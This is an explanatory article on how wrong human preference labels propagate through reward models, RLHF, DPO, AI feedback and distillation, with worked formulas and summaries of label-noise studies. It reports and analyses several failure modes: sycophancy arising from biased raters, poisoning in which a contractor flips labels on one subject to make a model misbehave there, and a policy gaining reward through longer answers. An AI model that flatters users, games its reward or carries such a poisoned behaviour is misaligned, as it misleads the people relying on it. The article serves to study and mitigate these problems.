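# How reward models, AI feedback and distillation pass on errors in human labels

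## Human labels, how they go wrong, and the routes by which they train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of internet text. This alone does not make it good at answering questions, so developers train it further on human judgments of what a good answer looks like. These judgments are called labels, and the people who supply them are called labelers, raters or annotators. Some labels are wrong. In the simplest pipelines, the final model learns directly from the labels. In many others, the labels train a separate model that supervises the final one, and this intermediate model can weaken or strengthen the raters' mistakes before passing them on.

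Human labels are either demonstrations, which are answers a person writes for the model to imitate, or comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. About 40 contractors did the labeling, with demonstrations covering some 13,000 prompts and comparisons covering 33,000. To save time, the contractors ranked four to nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

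Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat, and adds that reheating surely kills whatever grew in it. The right answer is no, because bacteria that grow in rice can leave a toxin that survives reheating. A labeler who writes a demonstration writes that answer. A labeler who makes a comparison sees it next to another answer, which agrees with the user and recommends heating the rice until it steams, and chooses between them. The developers want the labeler to choose the correct answer. A judgment that differs from the one the developers want is a corrupted label, whatever the reason.

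### Noise, bias and sabotage

The effect of a wrong label on training depends heavily on why it is wrong. A rater may hit the wrong button, or may be tired and choose without reading. These errors are random noise because they do not depend on what the answers contain. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges some items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. If the rater tosses a coin on 40% of items, half of those labels match the careful choice by luck, so the flip rate ε (the probability that the recorded preference is the reverse of the true one) is 20%.

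Raters who have never heard of the toxin choose the answer that agrees with the user because it looks friendly and sensible to them. A hundred more raters with the same gap in their knowledge will choose it too. This is systematic bias, and a bias towards agreement is one source of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Developers can also introduce bias through their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training labels, but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, since those were what the researchers really cared about. A labeler could follow the training instructions exactly and still produce a label that the developers did not, on reflection, want.

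Adversarial corruption, or poisoning, is deliberate. A contractor with a grudge could reverse the label on every comparison that mentions rice and label everything else honestly. The model would then behave normally except on that subject. Liu and colleagues point to earlier work on a milder form, in which raters misreport their preferences to pull the aggregate toward their own interests.

Asking more people reduces random noise but does little against bias. A majority of a hundred raters will outvote the misclicks on the rice question, but not a misconception that most of them share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) formalize this distinction in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Shifts in judgment that are independent across raters and centered on a stable preference act as extra noise, which averaging reduces. A persistent shift in one direction survives averaging even when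 the raters work independently. They hypothesize that the stress of annotation work causes such a shift, and propose to test this but have not yet measured it.

### Disagreement between raters

In a variant of the example, both answers tell the user to throw the rice away, but one does so in a sentence and the other explains the toxin. A rater who likes brevity picks the short answer, a rater who likes reasons picks the long one, and neither has made a mistake. Liu and colleagues consider this normal for preference data, which they say typically has no "true label". Image classification is different, since a photograph either contains a cat or does not. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) likewise describes preference datasets as containing both incorrect and ambiguous preferences.

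In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a bride-to-be worried that she would cry while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. She also described trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both subjects but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was entirely accurate but left out most of the post. Four raters chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The raters' written instructions listed several qualities to weigh and stated that there were no hard rules for trading them off, so it is difficult to call either group wrong.

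### How often human labels go wrong

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite 76% human agreement for the summarization data and 73% for general instructions, where choosing at random between two options would give 50%. The figures in the original papers vary with who was compared. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one subset of the summarization data, that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the same subset, and that labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time across the training data. For InstructGPT, agreement was 72.6% among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a second group who had not taken the screening test.

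Agreement varied widely around these averages. In the summarization project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other reached about 95%, which suggests that much of the ordinary disagreement came from unsettled criteria rather than carelessness. An earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had much lower agreement between its researchers and its hired labelers. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the labelers rated that project's final summaries highly, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. This was a systematic bias, and it was discovered only because people other than the labelers looked at the summaries.

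A 73% agreement rate doesn't imply a 27% error rate, because the same agreement can arise from different rates of error. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and each rater independently misses it with probability ε. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². This equals 73% when ε is about 16%. But agreement would also be 73% if nobody made mistakes and 16% of people sincerely preferred the other answer on each pair. Taking a majority vote doesn't show which explanation is correct. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, and both explanations predict about 78%. Raters can also agree perfectly when every label is wrong, as they would if they all shared the misconception about rice.

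A much more alarming figure dates from 2026. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic error detector over HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 38.97%. The detector was Cleanlab, a software library that implements a method known as confident learning. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, explain how it works:

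1. Train a classifier on the labels and collect its predicted probabilities on items held out from its training.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate how often items of each true class carry each recorded label. The estimated share of mismatches is the error rate.
3. Flag that share of the dataset, starting with the items where the classifier gives the recorded label the least probability compared with the best alternative.

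So the 39% measures how many labels a classifier flags as implausible, not how many are wrong. When Northcutt and colleagues had people check such flags on ten standard image, text and audio datasets, an average of 51% were real errors. The method can also miss most of the wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared it with a full review of 40,000 scanned document pages. Depending on the classifier, 40% to 57% of the flags were right, but they caught less than a quarter of the wrong labels. The method estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, while the review found 11.8%.

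HH-RLHF is a harder case than either because each of its labels compares two responses. Pan and colleagues set up their task around single responses, so the flagged samples appear to be individual answers. If an answer won only because the other was worse, it will look mislabeled to a classifier that never sees the other. Their results across datasets fit this suspicion. In three datasets where the labels were scores for individual responses, the detector flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of samples. In the two built from comparisons, HH-RLHF and a collection of Reddit preferences, it flagged 39% and 48%, while a classifier that guessed at random would disagree with half of all labels. The method also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, but Pan and colleagues argue that in preference data it varies from item to item.

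Another audit, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, judge pairs from the HH-RLHF test split. Gemini judged the human label wrong on 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs and 31.5% of those flagged by the audit's detector. Its judgments are weak evidence, since any two of the three AI models that judged the pairs agreed on only 60% to 68% of them. The audit found 191 errors by Gemini's count, but all three models confirmed only 38. Liu and colleagues cite several papers that put preference noise above 20% in many datasets. For HH-RLHF, a noise rate of about one label in five is easier to defend than two in five, though even the lower figure includes differences in taste as well as mistakes.

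Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested whether raters score the same content consistently. One rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases where a rater gave identical content scores at least 15 points apart, the paper classes 57% as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion but must enter a number, and 32% as preferences the rater formed on the spot.

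The inconsistent raters were also more permissive. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the ratings averaged 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, a large effect from what most pipelines would treat as harmless noise. However, these were harm ratings of prompts, not choices between answers, and consistency does not prove that a rater is right. The paper also leaves open whether such filtering improves a model trained on the data. Stiennon and colleagues had tried something similar, leaving out workers who agreed poorly with the researchers, and it did not help.

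### Four routes from a label to a model

In **direct training**, every label comes from a human and is used to train the final model itself. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person writes a demonstration, and training makes the model more likely to produce those words. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a person compares two answers, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training, and training discourages the policy from moving too far from it.

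**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** For InstructGPT, humans wrote demonstrations to train a starting model by SFT, then ranked the model's answers. Those rankings trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the policy answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the policy toward higher scores. The 31,000 prompts in this step had no human labels, so one click on the rice question can shape scores for questions about old sushi and lukewarm chicken that no rater saw. The reward model matched the choices of its own labelers 72.4% of the time and those of labelers outside its training data 69.6% of the time, which is close to how often two labelers matched each other.

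**AI feedback.** A model, called the judge, compares or scores the answers. For UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the answers. Its scores can then train a reward model, or a policy directly, just as human labels would. People still write the judge's instructions, and human labels also influence the judge through its earlier training. If the raters whose labels trained the judge liked answers that agree with the user, the judge may pick the wrong answer about the rice, even though no person compared the answers.

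In **distillation**, a teacher model writes answers, and a student model trains to imitate them as if they were demonstrations. The teacher supplies every label the student sees, so human errors reach the student only through their effect on the teacher.

Developers combine these routes. For example, a developer may train a teacher model with RLHF, partly on AI feedback, and then distill it into a smaller model, so the influence of an original human label passes through several models.

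### The formulas behind preference training

To turn clicks into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer y a score r(y) and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% preference, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The formula has no separate term for mistakes, so if 60% of clicks go to one answer, the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, whether the other 40% came from misclicks, ignorance or taste. Random flips at rate ε turn a true preference probability p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p. If ε is below one half, this moves the preference closer to 50%, which shrinks the gap but does not reverse it.

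The policy then trains to earn a high score without straying too far from the reference model. For a prompt x, it maximizes the average over its own answers of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training.

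This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

In the rice question, if the reference model gives the correct and the agreeable answer equally often and 60% of raters wrongly click on the agreeable one, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. This rises to 84% at β = 0.25 and 98% at β = 0.1. If only 40% of raters get it wrong, the same three settings give 40%, 16% and 2%. Stronger optimization (a smaller β) exaggerates whatever the majority of the labels favors, so an error becomes more common if most raters make it and rarer if only a minority do. Developers do use small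 values, such as 0.05 in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues and 0.001 in those of Pan and colleagues, but actual training can end well short of the theoretical optimum. Pan and colleagues stopped after 20 training steps to avoid over-optimization.

DPO comes from the same equation. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Z term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the difference can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and the policy can train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. RLHF and DPO therefore make the same assumption about how clicks arise, and neither has a term for mistakes.

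### Dampened or amplified, compared with what

A training stage dampens an error if its output shows less of the error than its input, and amplifies it if its output shows more. Which of these happens can depend on what counts as the input. Suppose 20% of the labels on food-safety questions wrongly favor the agreeable answer, and the starting model gives such answers 10% of the time. Training raises that rate to 15%, whereas the same training on clean labels would have lowered it to 5%.

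| Baseline | Its error rate | Verdict on the trained model's 15% |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | 20% | Dampened |
| The starting model | 10% | Amplified |
| A model trained on clean labels | 5% | Amplified threefold |

All three verdicts are correct, and published studies do not share a baseline. Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy, as described by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, analyzes how behavior drifts from the starting model. Shen and colleagues deliberately flip a share of the labels and compare the resulting reward model with one trained on the original labels. Such comparisons are common, but the original labels also contain errors. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF has more built-in noise than other datasets, so an experiment that flips 30% of its labels measures the damage from adding errors to an unknown number already there.

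## What a reward model keeps and discards from faulty labels

How far random flips weaken a preference follows from the two ways in which the record can show a win for answer A over answer B. Suppose careful raters would choose A with probability P, and each choice then flips with probability ε. Either the rater chose A and the label survived, with probability (1 − ε)P, or the rater chose B and the label flipped, with probability ε(1 − P). Adding the two gives

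observed preference = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

Subtracting one half leaves (1 − 2ε)(P − ½), so the flips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. The lead keeps its sign whenever ε is below ½.

If P = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the observed preference is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. The Bradley-Terry gap, the logarithm of the odds, falls from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. With unlimited data of this kind, a reward model would still score A higher, but by only about a third of the right amount.

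Large gaps shrink the most, so a dangerous answer looks only a little worse than a mediocre one. The observed preference cannot exceed 1 − ε, which is 70% here, however strong the true preference is, so no observed gap can exceed 0.85. A pair that careful raters would decide the same way 99 times out of 100 has a true gap of 4.6 and an observed gap of 0.83. That is 18% of the true gap, compared with 35% for the 80% pair and 40% for a nearly even pair.

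### How many more labels the flips cost

The smaller lead also takes more labels to detect. Sampling error in a win rate falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead that is 1 − 2ε times as large takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. A flip rate of ε = 0.3 requires about 6.25 times as many, 0.4 requires 25 times and 0.45 requires 100 times. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove an error bound with the same scaling for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate.

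The rule is only approximate. For the 80% pair, the expected win rate is two standard errors above one half with about 7 clean labels, or with about 65 labels when some are flipped. This ninefold increase differs from the rule because clean labels on a lopsided pair also vary less.

Hardly any dataset has 65 labels for one pair, and public datasets usually have only one. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating a preference between 30% and 70% to within ten points at 95% confidence takes 81 to 97 annotations. A reward model compensates for the shortage by pooling labels across pairs. Labels on similar questions all adjust the same parameters, so independent mistakes among them partly cancel. The cancellation is never complete, and the remaining error is more likely to reverse the ranking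 of close pairs because, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes, an estimation error reverses a ranking only when it exceeds the margin between the two answers.

### Why a shared bias survives any amount of data

Pooling does nothing for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a rater's choice as

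attention × (difference in true value) + default,

where the attention term measures how well the rater can see the difference that matters, and the default covers habits such as a liking for familiar formats. Suppose the correct answer about the rice is better by 1 unit, raters pick up only half of that difference, and the friendly tone of the agreeable answer is worth 0.9 to them. The correct answer then scores 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and about 60% of raters choose the wrong one.

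Xing shows that if each answer carries a fixed bonus of this kind, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data perfectly, so the comparisons don't reveal the bias. The fitted score is the attention-weighted value plus the bonus. More labels make the estimate of the bias more precise but don't reduce the bias. With 100 labels, the wrong answer's share would be 60%, give or take 5 points, and with 10,000 it would be 60%, give or take half a point.

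Better statistical methods also cannot recover the true values from the comparisons alone. Xing proves that for any set of true values, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way raters cannot see. Telling these apart requires information from outside the comparisons, such as the judgment of someone who knows about the toxin.

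### What happened when researchers flipped the labels

Shen and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF, and votes from the LMSYS chatbot-comparison website. They trained reward models on this data from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, then measured how often each reward model picked the labeled winner on an evaluation set. The table gives the result as a share of the best accuracy for each combination of dataset and base model.

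| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but the percentages of accuracy retained understate the damage, because guessing also retains a good deal. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing retains 71% of it. Retaining 95% would mean an accuracy of 66.5%, which loses about a sixth of the advantage over guessing. Retaining 79% would mean an accuracy of about 55%, which loses about three quarters of that advantage.

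As the flip rate rose, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5 but stayed on the same side of it, much as expected from the algebra. Calibration improved. For UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086 at 30% flips. This is not a reason to add noise, because a model that predicts 50% for every pair has no calibration error but can't identify the better response.

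*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when random labels replaced a quarter of the training labels, and to 75.7% when they replaced half. Replacing labels at random is milder than flipping them, because a random label is sometimes right.

### What ranking accuracy hides

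Ranking accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but policy training also uses the size of the gap, because the optimal policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). A reward model with the true gap of 1.39 and one with the shrunken gap of 0.49 both rank the 80% pair correctly. But if the reference model gives both answers equally often and β = 0.25, the optimal policy gives the worse answer 0.4% of the time with the true gap and 12% of the time with the shrunken gap.

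Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured both quantities for two reward models on HH-RLHF. For the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by just 0.9 points, and accuracy was still above 61% with 30% flipped. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers had already halved at 16%. For the larger model, with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at 33%. The formula's prediction for close pairs, 25%, lies between the two. Wu could detect even the 10% corruption statistically, but only by training several models or comparing against a clean one, and developers normally have neither.

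A developer can't fully undo the effect of the flips by rescaling the scores or lowering β, because the flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. Rescaling also enlarges the estimation error in the scores along with the signal.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows experimentally that poor separation between answers slows training even when all rewards are on a common scale. The experiment used an existing reward model as the simulated truth, and a version of it that ranked every pair identically but scored the answers closer together. Policies trained on this perfectly accurate version improved significantly more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The paper also proves that training must be slow when the reward has low variance across a policy's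 likely answers. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where the gains from the less accurate reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

### An early attempt to find the bad pairs

In 2024, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* used the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers to look for faulty labels in HH-RLHF. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaged the gap for each pair across the models. For about 25% of pairs the average was negative, so the models scored the rejected answer higher even though they had been trained to prefer the chosen one. Many other pairs had gaps close to zero. In one, with an average gap of 0.0027, a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers asked what kind the user wanted.

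As a check, the researchers compared the human labels on held-out pairs with the choices of GPT-4, then among the strongest models. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The researchers also sorted the training data by gap, split it into tenths, and trained a separate reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing, and the rest did better than guessing.

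Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth made that data helpful instead of harmful. Label smoothing, which replaces a certain "A wins" with, say, "A wins with 90% probability", also limited the damage and kept the reward model from relying on surface patterns in the most lopsided pairs. Reinforcement learning was steadier with the corrected reward models. Without a KL penalty, the policy moved away from its starting point at an even pace, whereas with the uncorrected reward model it moved away abruptly late in training. As judged by GPT-4 Turbo, responses improved markedly on harmful prompts and less on ordinary requests for help.

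The ten models learned from the labels they were voting on, which limits the errors their vote can find. On the rice question, 60% of raters choose the agreeable answer, so all ten models would learn to score that answer higher. The correct labels from the other 40% would then show negative gaps, and flipping them would make every label on that question wrong.

### When the flip rate depends on the example

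Raters are much more likely to misjudge a fluent, subtly false answer than one that ignores an explicit instruction, so assuming a single flip rate for every pair is convenient but inaccurate. The flip rate is better described as a function ε(x) of the example x. Where ε(x) exceeds one half, most labels are wrong, and averaging them gives the wrong answer.

When some comparisons are harder than others, a reward model can rank answers wrongly even if the majority of raters is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, in descending order of true quality. Raters barely notice what makes A better than the others but easily see that B is better than C. Suppose A gets 52.5% of the votes against B and 52.5% against C, while B gets 62% against C. The Bradley-Terry fit gives C a score of 0, A about 0.27 and B about 0.33. B scores higher than A because it beats C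 by a wider margin, even though most raters preferred A to B. Xing also found cycles in human votes from Chatbot Arena that no single set of scores can reproduce, and that go beyond what sampling noise explains.

Example-dependent errors also don't average out the way random flips do. When the mistakes come from a misconception, labels on similar questions repeat the same mistake, so the reward model has few conflicting labels to average and learns the error as if it were a preference. A large network trained for long enough can also memorize isolated mistakes, because most pairs have only one label and no second label to contradict it.

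The validation curves in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* fit this account. The uncorrected reward model kept improving on the original validation labels until about step 4,500, while its accuracy on labels from GPT-4 fluctuated. The original validation labels reflect the same raters' habits as the training labels, so a model that learns those habits, including the mistakes, does well on the validation labels.

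The location of the errors can matter as much as their number. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in three ways and counted how often the resulting reward model's choice on test pairs differed from that of a model trained on clean labels. The choices differed on 20% of pairs when the flips were random, 23% when they fell on the clearest pairs, and 40% when they fell on the closest, nearly as many as the 44% from flipping half of all labels at random. Human labels are also least reliable on close pairs. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on fewer than half of the closest fifth of HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 83% of the fifth that were furthest apart. They recommend dropping close pairs, and report better reward models and policies despite the smaller dataset.

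### Two remedies from 2026

Newer methods estimate which individual labels to distrust instead of discarding whole categories of data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) predicts flipped labels from features such as answer length, for policies that train directly on comparisons. For reward models, two methods from overlapping teams use optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two collections of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Both methods work with labels on single answers, such as helpfulness ratings.

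SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, matches dataset labels to the reward model's current predictions. The penalty for each match is the distance in meaning between two answers plus the disagreement between the label on one and the predicted score of the other. A label that contradicts the predictions for similar answers therefore gets a high penalty. Ordinary optimal transport would still have to match that label, but SelectiveRM matches only a chosen fraction of the data, so the labels with the highest penalties drop out of the training update. The best fraction is about one minus the noise rate, which a developer would have to estimate.

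Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, add a small set of trusted labels, equal to 5% of the training data in their experiments. The method has four steps:

1. For each answer, a small network predicts two flip rates: μ(x), the chance that a good answer carries a bad label, and ν(x), the chance of the reverse.
2. The method uses these rates to undo the flips on average, replacing a label r (1 for good, 0 for bad) with (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
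3. Optimal transport compares the corrected labels with trusted labels on similar answers, and training adjusts the predicted rates to bring the two sets closer.
4. The reward model trains with a loss corrected by the same rates.

If both flip rates are 0.3, a good label becomes 1.75 and a bad label becomes −0.75. A truly good answer has a 70% chance of a good label and a 30% chance of a bad one, so its corrected label averages exactly 1. The correction is right on average but makes individual values more extreme, so it needs plenty of data. Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same correction to DPO with one flip rate for all pairs.

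The CleanRM experiments compared both methods on three datasets, with simulated errors added to the training labels but not the test labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
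| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best rival method with trusted labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate rate for each answer accounts for much of the gain (second row). The policy improved too. On FFT, a safety benchmark, a Qwen3-8B policy scored 0.287 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.432 with SelectiveRM and 0.515 with CleanRM. But CleanRM did not have the lowest mean absolute error on any of the three datasets, so its advantage depends partly on the measure.

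The test conditions also suited the method. The researchers generated the errors from a reward model's predictions, so the flip rates did vary smoothly with the content of the answers. The trusted labels came from the same source as the labels the researchers corrupted. Neither method's experiments included HH-RLHF, where worries about human labels are greatest, and CleanRM does not yet extend to comparisons.

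Both methods' assumptions fail when raters share a misconception. SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels are more consistent with their neighbors than wrong ones. If most raters approve of reheating the rice, the correct labels are less consistent with their neighbors, and the method discards them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for adversarial noise that imitates a clean pattern. CleanRM can do better if its trusted set includes food-safety answers labeled by someone who knows the subject, but its guarantee requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every answer. If 60% of raters approve of the wrong advice and 60% reject the right advice, the sum is 1.2 and the guarantee no longer holds.

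### Accuracy on new kinds of response

Most of these accuracy figures were measured on answers much like those in the training data. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers written by the policy, which changes as it trains. A reward model that is accurate on answers like its training data can still be inaccurate on the policy's answers.

Razin and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback answers, which other models had written, and another on answers from the policy that was about to be trained. The reward model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs of the policy's answers. The one trained on the policy's answers scored 63.0% and 66.0%. When three quarters of the training prompts had the policy's answers and the rest had UltraFeedback's, accuracy was 73.2% and 65.6%, close to the higher score on each set. All the labels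 came from the simulated truth, with no errors added, so faulty labels did not cause the drop from 76.2% to 58.7%.

More labels of the same kind do not reliably close such a gap. Shen and colleagues found that enlarging a dataset usually raised accuracy on its own evaluation pairs, but often did nothing for RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* instead adjusted the reward model before each ordinary update to spread out its scores on the policy's newest answers, and reported steady improvement over three to four rounds of RLHF. This restores the separation between scores but adds no information about which of the new answers is better.

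Faulty labels can widen the gap between a reward model's accuracy on familiar responses and its accuracy on new ones, without the usual tests revealing it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared rewards learned with and without labeling errors in simulated control tasks. The reward learned from faulty labels looked closer to the true reward than the one learned from correct labels on behavior like that in the training data, but was further from it on behavior that arose during policy training.

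In Wu's language reward models, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 after 30% of the labels were flipped at random. The scores depended more on length as the labels carried less information about content, so a policy may be able to raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better.

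## Training a model directly on faulty labels

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on wrong demonstrations in the same way as right ones. The loss for a prompt x and a demonstration y is −log π(y|x), added up word by word, and training lowers it by making those words more probable. If 20% of the demonstrations about leftover rice wrongly recommend reheating it, the loss is lowest when the model recommends reheating 20% of the time. One user in five would then get the bad advice if the developer samples answers from the model, but none would if the developer always takes the most probable answer. If 60% of the demonstrations were wrong, taking the most probable answer would give the bad advice every time.

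Training on a demonstration changes the model more strongly for words the model considers less probable. The gradient on a word's raw score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, has a size of one minus the word's probability, which is 0.05 for a word at 95% and 0.95 for a word at 5%. A model that already gives the correct words about the toxin a high probability therefore changes little when trained on one more correct demonstration, but a good deal when trained on a wrong one.

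A model can still rely on its pretrained knowledge if the mistakes in the labels are scattered. Scattered mistakes pull the model in different directions and partly cancel, while the correct demonstrations pull it in a consistent direction. *When Human Preferences Flip* cites evidence that networks learn general patterns first and fit noisy examples later. Repeated passes over the same data weaken this protection. Once the model has learned the general pattern, the mistakes account for much of the remaining loss, and each further pass is another chance to memorize them.

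In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had a small language model write demonstrations for school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following, then trained a larger model on them. The larger model outperformed the small one on new prompts in every setting, so training reduced errors relative to the demonstrations. But it did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations. They warn that such a model is likely to repeat memorized mistakes on prompts from its own training data.

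In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, varying the share of correct answers from 10% to 90%. In finance, health and law, the model's scores on questions from the same subject rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct answers and then leveled off. Coding scores rose more gradually.

The paper contradicts itself about small amounts of bad data. Its abstract reports that 10–25% wrong answers "dramatically degrade domain performance", but its results section calls the effect insignificant, and a figure caption places the steep drop beyond 50%. The graphs also use GPT-4o without fine-tuning as the point for 100% correct data. The gap between that point and the model trained on 90% correct data therefore includes any harm from fine-tuning itself, so it can't show how much harm the 10%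 of wrong answers caused.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO trains on a labeled pair with the loss

L = −log σ(Δ), where Δ = β log[π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)].

The margin Δ is positive if the policy favors the chosen answer more than the reference model does, and negative if it favors it less. Differentiating gives

∇L = −β σ(−Δ) [∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x)].

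A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one. The factor σ(−Δ) weights each pair. It is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.5 at 0, and 0.95 at −3, so pairs that the model ranks against their labels get the most weight.

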